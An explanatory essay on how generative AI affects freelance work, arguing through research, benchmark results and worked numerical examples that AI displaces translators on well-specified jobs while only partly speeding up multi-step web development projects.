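# Why generative AI may raise productivity for web developers while reducing demand for translators

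## Freelance jobs, tasks and the claim about translators and web developers

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or computer code in response to a written request. The language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on November 30, 2022, can both translate a contract and write the code for a web page. Using early data from a freelance platform, a website where clients post jobs and hire independent workers, Qiao, Rui and Xiong (2023) estimated in *AI and Jobs* that after ChatGPT's release translators took on about 9 percent fewer jobs and web developers about 6 percent more.

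The usual explanation is that AI replaces people on narrow language jobs and helps them on projects with many steps. Judging this explanation requires distinguishing productivity, which is output per hour, from demand, which is how much work clients buy from freelancers. AI can raise productivity while demand falls, and much of the argument about translators and web developers is about when that happens.

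### How a freelance platform works

A client posts a job with a description and either a total price or a guide to the hourly rate and likely duration. Interested freelancers send proposals, and the client picks one or more of them. On Upwork, one of the largest platforms, freelancers pay for each proposal in tokens that cost $0.15 each. According to Upwork's *About Connects*, paying does not guarantee that the client will look at the proposal. When clients post fewer jobs, the freelancers who stay on the platform can therefore expect to spend more on failed proposals for each job they win.

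In a fixed-price contract, the client and freelancer agree on a sum for a defined result. Upwork holds the client's money from before the work begins and releases it when the client approves the result, or after 14 days if the client does not respond. In an hourly contract, the freelancer logs time and Upwork bills the client weekly. The choice depends largely on how much the client knows at the start. Upwork's *Hourly vs. Fixed-Rate Projects* recommends a fixed price for clearly defined work, such as translating a 20-page document from English into Spanish within a week, and hourly pay for work whose scope may shift. Its fixed-price examples also include a clearly defined mobile app feature, so not all software work is open-ended. Still, in the records that Qiao and colleagues collected, an hourly rate appears in about 27 percent of the months in which a translator took on translation work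 and about 57 percent of the equivalent months for web developers, which is broadly consistent with the guide.

After a job, the client rates the freelancer. Some of this feedback is public, and Upwork keeps the rest private, including a 0-to-10 answer on whether the client would recommend the freelancer. Upwork combines feedback and contract history into a Job Success Score. A score of 90 percent or more is excellent, and one below 79 percent can make new work hard to find. The score covers at most the past two years, so a freelancer who goes a long time without jobs loses income now and may have less recent work on record to help win jobs later.

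These arrangements make platforms a good place to look for early effects. A client who no longer needs a translator can stop posting jobs, whereas an employer who needs less translation still has a salaried translator with a contract, a notice period and other duties. In *Is generative AI a job killer?*, an article for the US think tank Brookings, the economists Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou add that many freelancers complete several projects a month, which gives researchers frequent data, while ordinary jobs combine so many activities that AI may automate some of them without the effect appearing in the statistics.

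Counts of freelance job posts cannot show why a client didn't post a job. The client may have turned to AI, hired someone directly, moved to another platform or run out of money. Freelancers are also a small and unusual part of the workforce.

### Jobs, tasks and two opposing effects

A job is one project that a client pays for, and a task is one of the steps needed to finish it. Translating a product leaflet is a job; its tasks include reading the original, drafting the translation, checking technical terms and proofreading. Building an online shop is also a job, but its tasks range from agreeing on what the client wants to designing pages, setting up a database, connecting a payment service and testing the result.

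Most of the disagreement arises because AI affects individual tasks, while clients pay for whole jobs. Substitution means AI does work that a client would otherwise have paid a person to do, so demand for that person falls. Complementarity means AI makes the person's remaining work more productive or more valuable, so demand holds or rises.

The standard framework for weighing these outcomes comes from Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), which treats production as a set of tasks that either people or machines carry out. When machines take over a task, people lose that work (the displacement effect). Automation also lowers costs, so customers buy more of the cheaper product and demand grows for the tasks people still do (the productivity effect). The creation of new tasks at which people have the advantage adds work too (the reinstatement effect). According to *New Insights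 on Past and Present Impacts of Automation*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, automation always reduces the share of output that goes to labour, but whether it also reduces the demand for labour depends on the relative size of the effects.

Acemoglu and Restrepo built the framework to explain changes in whole industries over decades. Qiao and colleagues use its terms for single occupations over ten months, where the framework is harder to apply. New tasks have little time to appear in ten months, and the money that customers save on cheaper translation may go to other occupations.

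The "productivity effect" refers to an increase in work for people, and a trade can become much more productive without getting one. Suppose translators work at 500 words an hour and clients order 100,000 words a month, which is 200 hours of paid work. With AI, the translators switch to post-editing, which means correcting a machine's draft, and reach 1,000 words an hour. Clients also start using AI tools to translate 60,000 of those words themselves (self-service). The translators finish the remaining 40,000 words in 40 hours, so their productivity has doubled and their paid hours have fallen by 80 percent. Even without self-service, their hours would halve unless clients ordered more, and clients would have to order twice as many words to restore the original 200 hours. The price elasticity of demand measures how strongly clients respond to a lower price.

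*Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) reports interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh, of whom 21 used generative AI in their work, 16 said it was replacing tasks, jobs or demand for people, and 13 were in both groups. A 24-year-old who builds websites said that she no longer writes 40 percent of her code herself. Among the nine interviewees in development, five used AI tools, five saw AI replacing work, and four did both. These are perceptions from a small group and do not measure demand, but they suggest that AI can both help and harm workers in the same trade.

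### The claim in four premises

Qiao and colleagues explain their result by the make-up of the jobs: web projects involve many different tasks and "require careful planning", so ChatGPT alone cannot complete them, whereas it can do most of what a typical translation job requires. The journal version, Qiao, Rui and Xiong (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, again reports displacement in translation and a productivity effect in web development. Spelled out, the explanation has four premises:

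1. A translation job is narrow and well specified, meaning that the client can state its input, output and standard of success in full before work starts, so AI can finish most of it.
2. A web project joins many different tasks and needs planning, so AI can finish only some of them.
3. Clients therefore replace translators but still hire developers.
4. Developers, now faster, win more work.

Two of these are about what AI can do, one is about what clients decide, and one is about how faster work leads to sales. Any one can fail without the others, and each needs different evidence.

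Many translation jobs are narrow, but *AI and jobs*, a research review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), offers a more careful test. It rates a task on the knowledge it requires, the clarity of its goal, its dependence on other tasks and the context it needs, and classifies it as complex if it scores high on at least three of the four. By this test, translating a product description is simple, but translating a contract that must hold up in a foreign court may not be. Job length gives a rough check on the premise that translation jobs are narrow. According to the summary in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), Teutloff and colleagues (2025) found that demand for writing and translation fell most sharply for short-term jobs.

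The premise that web projects need human planning is the most likely to go out of date. Qiao and colleagues described a ChatGPT that could check code, look up functions and handle basic modules. AI agents, which plan and carry out many steps with little human input, now do some of that planning, so evidence on agents is directly relevant. So is evidence on how closely a project's tasks depend on one another. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a joint report by researchers at OpenAI and Upwork, cites a theory by Garicano, Li and Wu that AI can take over one task and narrow the person's job when the tasks are only loosely tied, but that the job stays whole when they depend on one another. A web project with many tasks can therefore still be open to substitution if a client can order its parts separately.

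The newest data on job posts fit poorly with the idea that clients will keep hiring web developers. Chin and colleagues found that between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, web development lost more of its share of Upwork job posts than any other category, 1.98 percentage points. Content writing lost 0.57 points, and translation was not among the fifteen largest gains or the fifteen largest losses. Because these are shares, a category can shrink while its number of posts grows. Mobile development gained 2.27 points over the same year, which suggests that some demand for programming shifted rather than disappeared. Earlier work by Demirci and colleagues (2025), described in the same summary as Teutloff's, also found a decline, with posts for automatable writing and coding jobs falling 21 percent relative to more manual ones. The evidence of falling demand for translation is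 more consistent. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that demand for substitutable skills such as writing and translation fell by 20 to 50 percent across studies of online platforms.

Even if clients keep hiring developers, developers will win more work only if working faster leads to lower prices or better sites and clients respond by buying more. Any extra work may also be shared unevenly. In Teutloff and colleagues' data, demand for skilled workers rose in trades that AI complements, while demand for novices in those trades fell. An average gain for developers could therefore hide a rise for skilled developers and a fall for novices.

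### Separating AI's effect from everything else

Freelance work rises and falls for many reasons, so a drop in translation jobs after November 2022 proves little alone. The usual remedy is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a comparison group over the same period. With invented numbers of jobs per worker per year:

| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT | Change |
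|---|---|---|---|
| Translators | 10 | 7 | −3 |
| Construction designers | 10 | 9 | −1 |

The estimated effect is (7 − 10) − (9 − 10) = −2. Translators lost three jobs, but the comparison group lost one even though ChatGPT had little effect on it, so only the other two count as the estimated effect of AI.

The estimates depend on the assumption of parallel trends, that without ChatGPT both groups would have changed by the same amount. This can't be tested directly, but researchers can check whether the groups followed similar trends before the release. Qiao and colleagues, who used construction designers as their comparison group, found no significant gaps in the months before it. They also paired freelancers with similar experience, numbers of jobs, prices and ratings, and left out November and December 2022 to avoid holiday effects and any anticipation of the release. Their regressions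 use the logarithm of the number of jobs, so an estimate of −0.094 for translators means a fall of 1 − e^(−0.094), or 9.0 percent.

A positive estimate does not necessarily mean that web developers gained jobs. If they had stayed at 10 jobs in the invented example while construction designers fell to 9, the estimate would still be a gain of one job. AI can also distort the estimate by affecting the comparison group, for instance if displaced translators start bidding for its jobs.

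### What an exposure score measures

Studies also need a rule for deciding which trades AI affects, and many use an AI exposure score. The most widely cited scores come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), which covers 19,265 tasks from O\*NET, a US database of occupations. Human raters and GPT-4, an OpenAI model, each judged whether a language model could cut the time a task takes by at least half with no loss of quality. They classed a task as directly exposed (E1) if a chatbot alone could do this, and as E2 if it would take further software built on the model.

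An occupation's score is the share of its tasks that are exposed, calculated in three ways: α counts only E1 tasks, β counts E1 tasks plus half of E2 tasks, and ζ counts both in full. An occupation with ten equally weighted tasks, four in E1 and four in E2, scores 40, 60 and 80 percent. Human raters gave interpreters and translators 76.5 percent on α, the highest of any occupation. Web and digital interface designers reached 100 percent on ζ but were not among the five highest on α. Both occupations are highly exposed, but the time savings for designers depend more on extra software.

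These exposure scores do not predict who will lose work. Eloundou and colleagues define exposure "without distinguishing between labor-augmenting or labor-displacing effects", and a tool that halves the time a task takes could leave a developer either busier or out of work. Their raters knew language models well but mostly did not work in the occupations they were judging. The employment data they paired with the scores leave out most freelancers because they mainly cover people who are not self-employed.

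The scores also date from 2023, and *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) describes a widening gap between what they can show and how later research uses them. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) argues that the validity of such scores "decays rapidly" as models improve, and distinguishes what workers could do with AI from what they actually do.

Chin and colleagues measured actual ChatGPT use in 63 categories of work. They divided each category's share of ChatGPT conversations in late 2025 by its share of Upwork posts in early 2023, then checked whether its share of posts had risen or fallen. The results for 43 categories fit simple substitution, in which categories with heavy ChatGPT use lose share and those with light use gain it. Of the other 20, six gained share despite heavy use and fourteen lost share despite light use.

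## How clients replace translators with AI

Translators lose work to AI when clients decide that a cheaper option is good enough, and for most texts clients now have three options. For example, a shop that wants a 2,000-word English page for a new product translated into German can pay a translator to write the German from scratch, pay someone to edit a machine translation, or paste the English into an AI tool and publish the result.

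### One product page, three routes

Translation agencies often publish their prices per word. Tradonline's *Translation Rates and Lead-times* lists €0.08 to €0.22, before tax, for specialised linguists who work on the whole text themselves, or €160 to €440 for the 2,000-word page. Another agency, AdHoc Translations, gives a 2026 range of $0.10 to $0.30 a word, depending on the languages, subject, file format, deadline and quality level. Agencies pay project managers and other costs from these prices, so the translator receives less. A translator who translates 3,000 words in an eight-hour day needs about 5 hours and 20 minutes for the page.

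Post-editing makes translation cheaper and faster. Circle Translations charges from €0.05 a word for machine-aided translation, or €100 for the product page, and up to €0.16 a word for expert translation of scientific and technical texts. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) found in an experiment that professional translators with access to AI finished 31 percent sooner than those without it. With the same saving, the product page would take about 3 hours and 40 minutes to translate.

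According to The Translation Company's *Translation Rates in 2026*, raw machine translation costs roughly $10 to $20 per million characters. At that rate, the shop can translate its page of about 12,000 characters into German itself for 12 to 24 cents, within seconds.

| Route | Client pays | Translator's time | Translator's loss on this job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human translation | €160–440 | about 5 h 20 min | none |
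| Post-editing | from €100 | about 3 h 40 min | part of the fee and part of the hours |
| Self-service | $0.12–0.24 | none | the whole fee, and the client's review |

Post-editing lowers a translator's hourly income if the fee falls by a larger share than the time the job takes. Hult (2026), in *Translators are losing jobs to AI that produces "consistently mediocre results"*, repeated an estimate from the website Boing Boing that post-editing pays 50 to 70 percent of what human translation used to pay. The estimate is rough, and the price ranges given with it ($0.05 to $0.15 a word against $0.15 to $0.30) suggest something closer to a third to a half. Under the 50 to 70 percent estimate, a translator who gets 70 percent of the old fee and takes 69 percent of the old time earns about as much per hour as before. At 50 percent of the old fee, hourly income falls by more than a quarter. At these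 fees, the translator needs 1.4 to 2 times as many jobs to earn the same total.

Clients can also require the higher speed in the contract. Slator's *Post-Editing Machine Translation according to the European Union* describes a €2.8 million call for bids in which an EU translation body set the number of pages that freelance translators and post-editors should produce per day.

AI may also take over post-editing. *Diagnose, Then Repair* (2026) describes an experiment on e-commerce texts much like the shop's page. One language model translated the texts from English into German and five other languages, a second assessed the drafts, and various other models post-edited them.

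### Which texts clients hand over

Translating the product page is a well-specified job. The shop has the whole text before work starts, wants the same content in German, and doesn't need to discuss anything. If it dislikes a sentence, it can ask the tool for another version immediately.

Clients were already replacing translators with machine translation before chatbots. *Does AI Replace Labor (yet)?*, a study of a large freelance platform, used Google's switch to translation by neural networks as a natural experiment. The number of translation jobs fell considerably in the languages that the new system covered, and the effect was greater for standardised jobs than for creative ones.

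Not every machine translation takes work from a translator, though. According to the European Commission's *Translating for Europe* (2025), its machine translation service handled 763.5 million pages in 2024, almost 400,000 for each of the 1,944 staff in the Commission's translation department that year. Nobody would have paid people to translate most of those pages. Heavy use of AI for translation is therefore weak evidence of lost jobs unless the number of translation jobs also falls.

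Clients mostly keep using human translators for texts in which an error would be expensive. Suppose a translator costs €300 more than the AI tool and lowers the chance of a serious error by two percentage points. Hiring the translator then saves money only if the error would cost more than €300 / 0.02 = €15,000. A clumsy sentence on a product page costs far less than that, but a wrong clause in a contract can cost far more.

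Courts and government agencies also require an expert human translator to sign off on some legal documents. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, quoted by Chemjobber (2023), described a translator named Leon who works on legal documents in English and Spanish, which requires a deep understanding of legal systems on both sides of the Atlantic.

A rule that a person must sign the text protects the translator's role better than the fee, because a machine can still write the first draft. In May 2026 the Translation Centre for the Bodies of the European Union, the EU body that sets daily page counts, invited bids for legal work in *Provision of translation and post-editing services regarding texts in the legal field* (2026). It still wanted people, but for post-editing, which means correcting machine translations, as well as for translation.

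Brand voice is harder to specify than legal accuracy, since a company may recognise its own style without being able to describe it. Tradonline addresses this by assigning the same linguists to a brand all year, so that what they learn on one job carries over to the next. This familiarity probably protects translators less than a legal signature does, because a client can give an AI tool a style guide and old translations, and getting the tone slightly wrong has only minor consequences.

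### Translation quality in 2025 and 2026

Every year the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) organises a contest in which people rate AI and human translations of the same texts. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, examined the contests in which annotators marked individual errors. The human translation ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but the best AI system beat it in all three pairs in 2024. Annotators found at least one error in 19 to 87 percent of the human translations' segments, depending on the year and language pair.

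*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that human translations made the top group in only 6 of 15 language pairs, even though the organisers had chosen harder texts for 2025. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system overall and beat the other models in 14 pairs. Speech was the most difficult material, probably because the systems worked from automatic transcripts that contained mistakes. In specialised tests, the best systems still had trouble with technical terms, grammatical gender and non-standard writing. Technical terms are the most likely of these to cause trouble on a product page.

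Literary texts were, surprisingly, the easiest category in 2025, but the English text was an amateur story from a fan fiction site. The organisers had also applied their method for finding difficult passages only to news, speech and social media posts. A published novel is harder to translate. In *The impact of postediting on AI generative translation in Yemeni context* (Al-wagieh and Shormani, 2026), 30 professional translators evaluated and post-edited ChatGPT's translations of Arabic and English literature. They generally thought human post-editing was necessary, above all for novels and drama, because the AI handled style, cultural references and figurative language poorly. The study used ChatGPT-4, which is now several generations old, and translators benefit if post-editing is considered necessary. Still, style is the area where it is hardest to define a good result in advance.

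In 2026 human translators returned to the top of the rankings. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) recomputed the human ratings of 44 entries in 16 language pairs, and translations that people wrote from scratch ranked first whichever way the scores were averaged. Post-editing, in which a person corrects a machine's draft, came second when scores were averaged by document but eighth, behind six AI systems, when they were averaged by segment, so it's not clear that it always improves on the best machine. The exact ranks deserve little weight, because people translated in only six of the pairs and raters scored different texts for different entries.

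The change since 2024 probably has more to do with the test than with any decline in AI. Many of the 2026 texts came with video or screenshots, and raters judged the translations against that material. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 88.6 out of 100 on text-only documents and 74.7 on those with video or screenshots. An ordinary product page is closer to the text-only documents.

### Clients who cannot read the result

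A shop that needs a German translation may have nobody who reads German. It can rely on ratings from earlier clients when it hires a freelancer, but with an AI tool it has to trust the output or find another way to check it.

Automatic quality scores are a poor way to check translations because they are least reliable when the translations being compared are all reasonably good. Kanojia and colleagues compared three widely used scoring tools with human judgments from 2025. Given two translations of the same passage, the tools agreed with people on which was better only 56 to 58 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

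In less common languages the failures can be much worse. Kanojia and colleagues had seven models produce up to 26 translations of each document and used automatic scores to choose the best one. In about 145 of 3,277 documents, the chosen translation was in the wrong language. Of 198 documents that should have been in Kazakh, 51 came out in Russian, and of 198 that should have been in Belarusian, 63 came out in Ukrainian or Russian. The candidates often included good translations, but the scoring tools scored fluent text in the neighbouring language higher. Adding a simple program that identifies languages removed the problem, so a client who knows about this risk can easily guard against it.

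Product pages contain many names, and wrong names are harder to catch. Kim and colleagues tested tools that score a machine's translation by comparing it with a human one. They replaced names in the human translation, for example changing a painting's artist from Vicente Siso to Pablo Picasso. One common tool scored the machine's output higher against the falsified version than against the original in 98 percent of cases, and even the best tool did so in 23 percent.

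The shop could also ask a chatbot to judge the translation. In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), an AI judge scored entries in 21 language pairs. It ranked human post-editing first or second in every pair that included it, but placed human translation from scratch mid-table, with an average rank of 13.3. Human raters had put translation from scratch at the top. One possible reason is that an AI judge gives higher scores to translations that stay close to the structure of the original, as post-edited drafts tend to do, and lower scores to the freer choices people make when translating from scratch. If so, a client who relies on an AI judge will undervalue what a good translator adds.

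Clients who can't judge the quality of a translation have a reason to hire a professional for anything important. They have little reason to pay more for a better translation of an ordinary page, because they can't see what it adds.

### Translators also work faster with AI

AI may still help translators. Merali recruited 300 through the platforms Freelancer and Fiverr, split evenly between Spanish, Hindi and Arabic. All had at least a year of professional experience. Each translated one English text without help, to measure their skill, and then five more, either alone or with one of thirteen language models. The models differed in training compute, the amount of calculation used to train them. Three experienced translators graded the results on a seven-point scale. Participants received $10 for the whole set and a $2 bonus for each translation that averaged six points or more.

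Translators took an average of 601 seconds per text without AI and 414 seconds with it. The average grade rose from 4.51 to 4.71, a difference that could be due to chance. Larger models helped more on every measure. For each tenfold increase in training compute, time fell by 12.3 percent, grades rose by a quarter of a point and earnings per minute rose by 16.1 percent. The average time saving of 31 percent covers all thirteen models, including weak ones, and the largest model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024. Translators who use current models may well save more time.

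The gains were uneven. Each tenfold increase in compute cut the time of translators who had been slow on the first text by 21.1 percent, and that of the fast ones by 4.9 percent. Part of the reason may be what del Rio-Chanona and colleagues call "passive pasting", or handing in AI output unchanged. They suggest it may explain the large gains of inexperienced workers in experiments on simple tasks. Translators who work faster by pasting AI output could lose work to the same ability of the model, because clients can paste the output themselves.

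Merali's translators earned more per minute because the payment for each text stayed the same however long it took. Clients outside an experiment are free to renegotiate, and the fee cuts for post-editing suggest that many do. Most translators also have the same tools. *CHORUS* (2026), a newer trial, timed 30 licensed English–Chinese translators as they edited sentences under two working arrangements. Participants reported using AI translation tools frequently, with a median of 4 on a five-point scale. When nearly everyone can work faster, no translator can charge extra for speed, and competition passes most of the saving on to clients. Translators' productivity has clearly gone up, so their difficulty lies in demand and pay.

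### Translator employment and pay

Demand for translators was weakening well before ChatGPT. Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labour markets in the United States after 2010, when Google released Translate as an app. Employment of translators did worse where people used Google Translate more. Because places with high use may differ in other ways, they also ran placebo tests and used an instrumental variable, an outside factor that shifts adoption without otherwise affecting translators' jobs. Both methods supported the result. Demand for foreign language skills also fell in all five languages they studied, including Spanish and Chinese.

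Frey estimates that about 28,000 more translator jobs would have been created between 2010 and 2023 without widespread machine translation. The estimate refers to jobs never created, not to layoffs. The US translation industry's revenue grew from $33.5 billion in 2012 to $37 billion in 2021, but this increase of about 10 percent was smaller than the rise in consumer prices, so real revenue fell. The growth in dollar sales is therefore not evidence that cheaper translation created enough new business to make up for the lost work.

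The translation software company wxrks objects that searches for Google Translate are a poor guide to how translation is bought and sold. Ordinary people use the tool to read web pages, while large companies buy translation through long-term contracts with agencies. The criticism is fair, but a poor measure of business use would normally make a real link harder to find, not create a false one. A bigger problem is that the employment figures combine translators with interpreters, who translate speech on the spot. Job losses among translators of written texts could be larger or smaller than the combined figure.

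Google Translate slowed the growth of the occupation, but the occupation is now shrinking. According to the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation*, the number of US translators has fallen markedly over the past five years, and their share of all employment is almost 20 percent below its peak. Their typical wages are now consistently below those of the economy as a whole. Those five years include the pandemic and its aftermath, so AI may not account for the entire fall.

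Headcounts track lost work better for salaried translators than for freelancers. An employee who loses their job drops out of the headcount, but a freelancer who loses half their work may still be counted as a translator. Salaried translators can also spend some of the hours that machine translation saves on other duties. For example, the European Commission's translation department edited 34,281 pages in 2024, mostly in English, to make the Commission's own writing clearer.

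Freelancers lose income directly when clients send fewer texts or pay less for them. In a 2024 survey that Frey cites, more than 75 percent of translators expected generative AI to reduce their income. Literary translators in Germany already earned little. A survey by their association, the VdÜ, put their average income at as little as €20,363 a year before tax. Low pay in literary translation predates language models, so that figure does not measure AI's effect. The best evidence of falling freelance income comes from platform records. In those studied by Qiao and colleagues, translators' earnings fell by about 30 percent after ChatGPT's release, far more than their number of jobs did.

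## Which parts of a web project AI speeds up

Translating a product page takes only a few steps, and AI can do most of them. Building a website takes more steps, and AI speeds up some far more than others. Suppose the shop that needed a German product page also hires a freelance developer to build its online store. The table splits the job into steps, with invented hours that total 100 without AI. The front end is what visitors see and use in the browser, and the back end is the server and database behind it.

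| Step | Hours without AI | What AI can do | How to check the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding out what the client wants | 12 | draft questions and summaries | ask the client |
| Design | 14 | generate pages from a description | look at them with the client |
| Front-end and back-end code | 40 | write most routine code | run it |
| Connecting other services, such as payments | 10 | write the connecting code | place trial orders |
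| Testing | 10 | write and run tests | partly by running the tests |
| Launch | 4 | prepare settings and instructions | visit the live site |
| Maintenance in the first months | 10 | find bugs, suggest fixes, write documentation | depends on the fix |

### What a developer gains at each step

The largest gains are in writing code. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, concludes that producing code is no longer the main obstacle when a task is self-contained and fully specified. Its examples include standard code that almost every project repeats and code that creates, reads, updates and deletes database records. Much of an online store is code of this kind, from product lists to customer accounts.

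The review attributes AI's uneven performance mainly to how easily someone can check the result. When a program crashes or fails a test, an AI tool can correct the code and try again without the developer. By that logic, AI should also be good at connecting a payment service, since a trial order either goes through or fails. This is an inference, because the main developer experiments don't time that step separately. AI can't shorten the wait if the payment company takes a week to approve the shop's account.

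Browser-based design tools such as v0 and Lovable turn a written description into working pages. v0 had 4 million users by late 2025, but Michels and colleagues found no peer-reviewed measurements of the quality of such pages, for example whether they adapt to different screens or work for people with disabilities. Even a mediocre first version may save time, because the client can react to something visible.

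Testing is harder to automate than it looks. In one experiment with models from 2024 that the review cites, 45.3 percent of AI-written tests passed when the model could imitate existing tests, and only 7.5 percent when it couldn't. Current tools run their own tests and revise them until they work. But AI still tends to write tests that confirm the code it has just written, so if it has misunderstood the shop's discount rule, the test may confirm the wrong discount.

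AI has produced its most impressive results in maintenance, and some of its worst. An AI system from the security company AISLE found all twelve of the previously unknown vulnerabilities that OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, fixed in January 2026. But only one of the five vulnerabilities that Anthropic's Mythos model reported as confirmed in the data-transfer program curl survived the maintainers' review. AI-written documentation is mostly good, and in one comparison AI's explanatory comments matched or beat the original developers' in 86.5 percent of cases. Another study found false statements in about a fifth of the comments that earlier models wrote, and running the code doesn't reveal such errors.

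AI probably helps least with finding out what the client wants. For example, a shop owner has to decide whether to accept returns from abroad, and AI can at most raise the question. This step also produces the specification that everyone checks later work against, so every test can miss a mistake made here.

### The bottleneck formula

Because AI helps with only some of the steps, the job as a whole speeds up by less than the coding does. Let *s* be the share of the original time that AI affects, and *k* the number of times faster it makes that share. The new total time, as a fraction of the old, is

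T = (1 − s) + s/k

and output per hour rises to 1/T times its old level. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. Code takes 40 of the store's 100 hours, so *s* is 0.4. If AI doubles coding speed, T = 0.6 + 0.4/2 = 0.8. The job takes 80 hours and output per hour rises by 25 percent, because 1/0.8 = 1.25.

An *s* of 0.9 means that AI speeds up nearly everything except the 12 hours spent finding out what the client wants. If AI again doubles the speed of the work it helps with, T = 0.1 + 0.9/2 = 0.55, and output per hour rises by 82 percent.

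| Output per hour, compared with no AI | AI doubles speed | AI works 10 times faster | AI's share takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI helps with 40% of the work | 1.25 times | 1.56 times | 1.67 times |
| AI helps with 90% of the work | 1.82 times | 5.26 times | 10 times |

A tool that doubles speed across 90 percent of the project therefore saves more time than one that writes all the code instantly but speeds up nothing else. AI agents could matter more than better code suggestions because they can raise both the share of the project that AI speeds up (*s*) and how much faster that share gets done (*k*).

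Dubach (2026) estimates on a personal blog that writing code takes 25 to 35 percent of the development cycle for software in general. At those shares, doubling coding speed raises output per hour by only 14 to 21 percent. A freelancer who works alone may well spend a larger share of the time on code.

The formula also assumes that the other steps take as long as before, but they may take more or less time. Faster coding can create more checking, for example. Michels and colleagues cite data that the company Faros AI collected from the development tools of 22,000 developers. By May 2026 individual output had risen, but the time teams spent reviewing code and the number of bugs per developer had grown several times faster. If the store's developer needs ten extra hours to check the AI's code, the job takes 90 hours and the gain in output per hour shrinks from 25 to 11 percent.

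On the other hand, developers can do something else while an agent works. One Microsoft developer surveyed for *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) described reviewing colleagues' code or sitting in meetings during rounds of prompting that took 10 to 15 minutes each. A freelancer could use that time to write proposals or work for another client.

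### Why the remaining human steps can gain value

The economist Michael Kremer's O-ring theory of 1993, named after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*, describes production in which one bad step spoils the whole product. An online store with beautiful pages and a broken checkout sells nothing, so good pages are worth more when the checkout works. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes the economist David Autor as saying that when machines make some steps cheaper or more reliable, "this increases the value of the remaining human links in the production chain."

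Gans and Goldfarb's *O-Ring Automation* (2026) adds that a worker who hands over some tasks can spend more time on the rest. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, an essay on the economist Alex Imas's newsletter, explains the model. A worker divides a fixed number of hours among several tasks, the quality of each task is proportional to the hours spent on it, and the product's value is all the qualities multiplied together.

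Suppose a developer has 40 hours for four steps, each hour spent on a step adds one point to its quality, and the site's value is the product of the four qualities. Spending 10 hours on each step gives a value of 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000. If AI does two of the steps at a quality of 8, the developer can spend 20 hours on each of the other two, and the value rises to 8 × 8 × 20 × 20 = 25,600. The site would be worse than without AI only if the AI's quality fell below 5.

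The developer in this example spends all the saved time on the same site. A freelancer paid a fixed price may instead finish early and start another job, in which case the other steps get no better. Extra hours also eventually bring diminishing returns, since twenty hours of talking to a shop owner are unlikely to be twice as useful as ten. The developer earns more only if clients notice the better site and pay for it.

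Still, the model is another reason to distrust AI exposure scores. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that the scores overstate job losses when tasks depend on one another in this way. A translator working on an ordinary product page has much less left to concentrate on once AI has produced the draft.

The protection may end abruptly. Imas points out in an essay that an employer gains most from automating the last task in a job, because only then can it stop paying the worker. A reader commented that people in such jobs may therefore become steadily more valuable until AI can do the final task, and then suddenly lose the work.

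### Why AI takes over runs of adjacent steps

In Gans and Goldfarb's model, a worker can keep the steps that AI does badly. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) show in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* why it may be more efficient to give AI some of those steps too. A person has to check the work each time AI hands it back, but if AI does several adjacent steps in one go, the person checks only the end result.

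In their model a person can do a step by hand or ask AI to do it. An AI attempt costs the person some time for instructions and checking, and it succeeds with a certain probability. The person repeats failed attempts, so the average cost of an AI step is the time per attempt divided by the probability of success. Their example has three steps, here with the average cost worked out:

| | Time by hand | Time per AI attempt | Probability of success | Average time with AI |
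|---|---|---|---|---|
| First step | 25 | 25 | 0.95 | 26.3 |
| Second step | 6 | 3.5 | 0.3 | 11.7 |
| Third step | 8 | 4 | 0.9 | 4.4 |

If each step is judged separately, the person should do the first two and AI only the third, for a total of 25 + 6 + 4.4 = 35.4 units. If AI does all three in a row, each attempt takes only the 4 units needed for the last step and succeeds with probability 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.2565, so the average is 4/0.2565 = 15.6 units. Although the AI fails about three times out of four, giving it all three steps takes less than half as many units because the person no longer does the long first step or checks its result.

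In the online store, the three steps could be writing the database code, connecting to the shop's old stock system and building the page that confirms an order. The developer would place a trial order and check only the confirmation page. If the page is wrong, the AI starts again.

The order of the steps matters as well as their difficulty. Demirer and colleagues give an example with two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. When the two kinds of step alternate, the cheapest arrangement uses no AI and costs 28. When the two steps that AI does fairly well are next to each other, AI does both and the cost falls to 24.2.

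They also looked for this pattern in real work. They combined human ratings of tasks' exposure to AI with data on what people use Anthropic's models for, and put each occupation's tasks in order. AI did neighbouring steps far more often than expected by chance. Among similar steps in different workflows, AI was more likely to do those whose neighbouring steps it also did. These findings are correlations, and a language model generated the task order for the occupations, but the same patterns appeared in business processes whose order practitioners had documented.

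The theory fits web projects well because coding, connecting services and testing come one after another. Together they take 60 of the store's 100 hours, so if AI doubles the speed of all three, output per hour rises by 43 percent instead of 25. Demirer and colleagues also expect progress to come in jumps, because better AI may change little until it is reliable enough to do a longer run of steps and people reorganise the work around it.

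The riskiest assumption is that one check at the end catches every mistake and takes no longer than checking the last step alone. An online store's confirmation page may look perfect while a security hole lets strangers read customers' addresses. A careful developer will also check some of the earlier steps, so AI saves less time.

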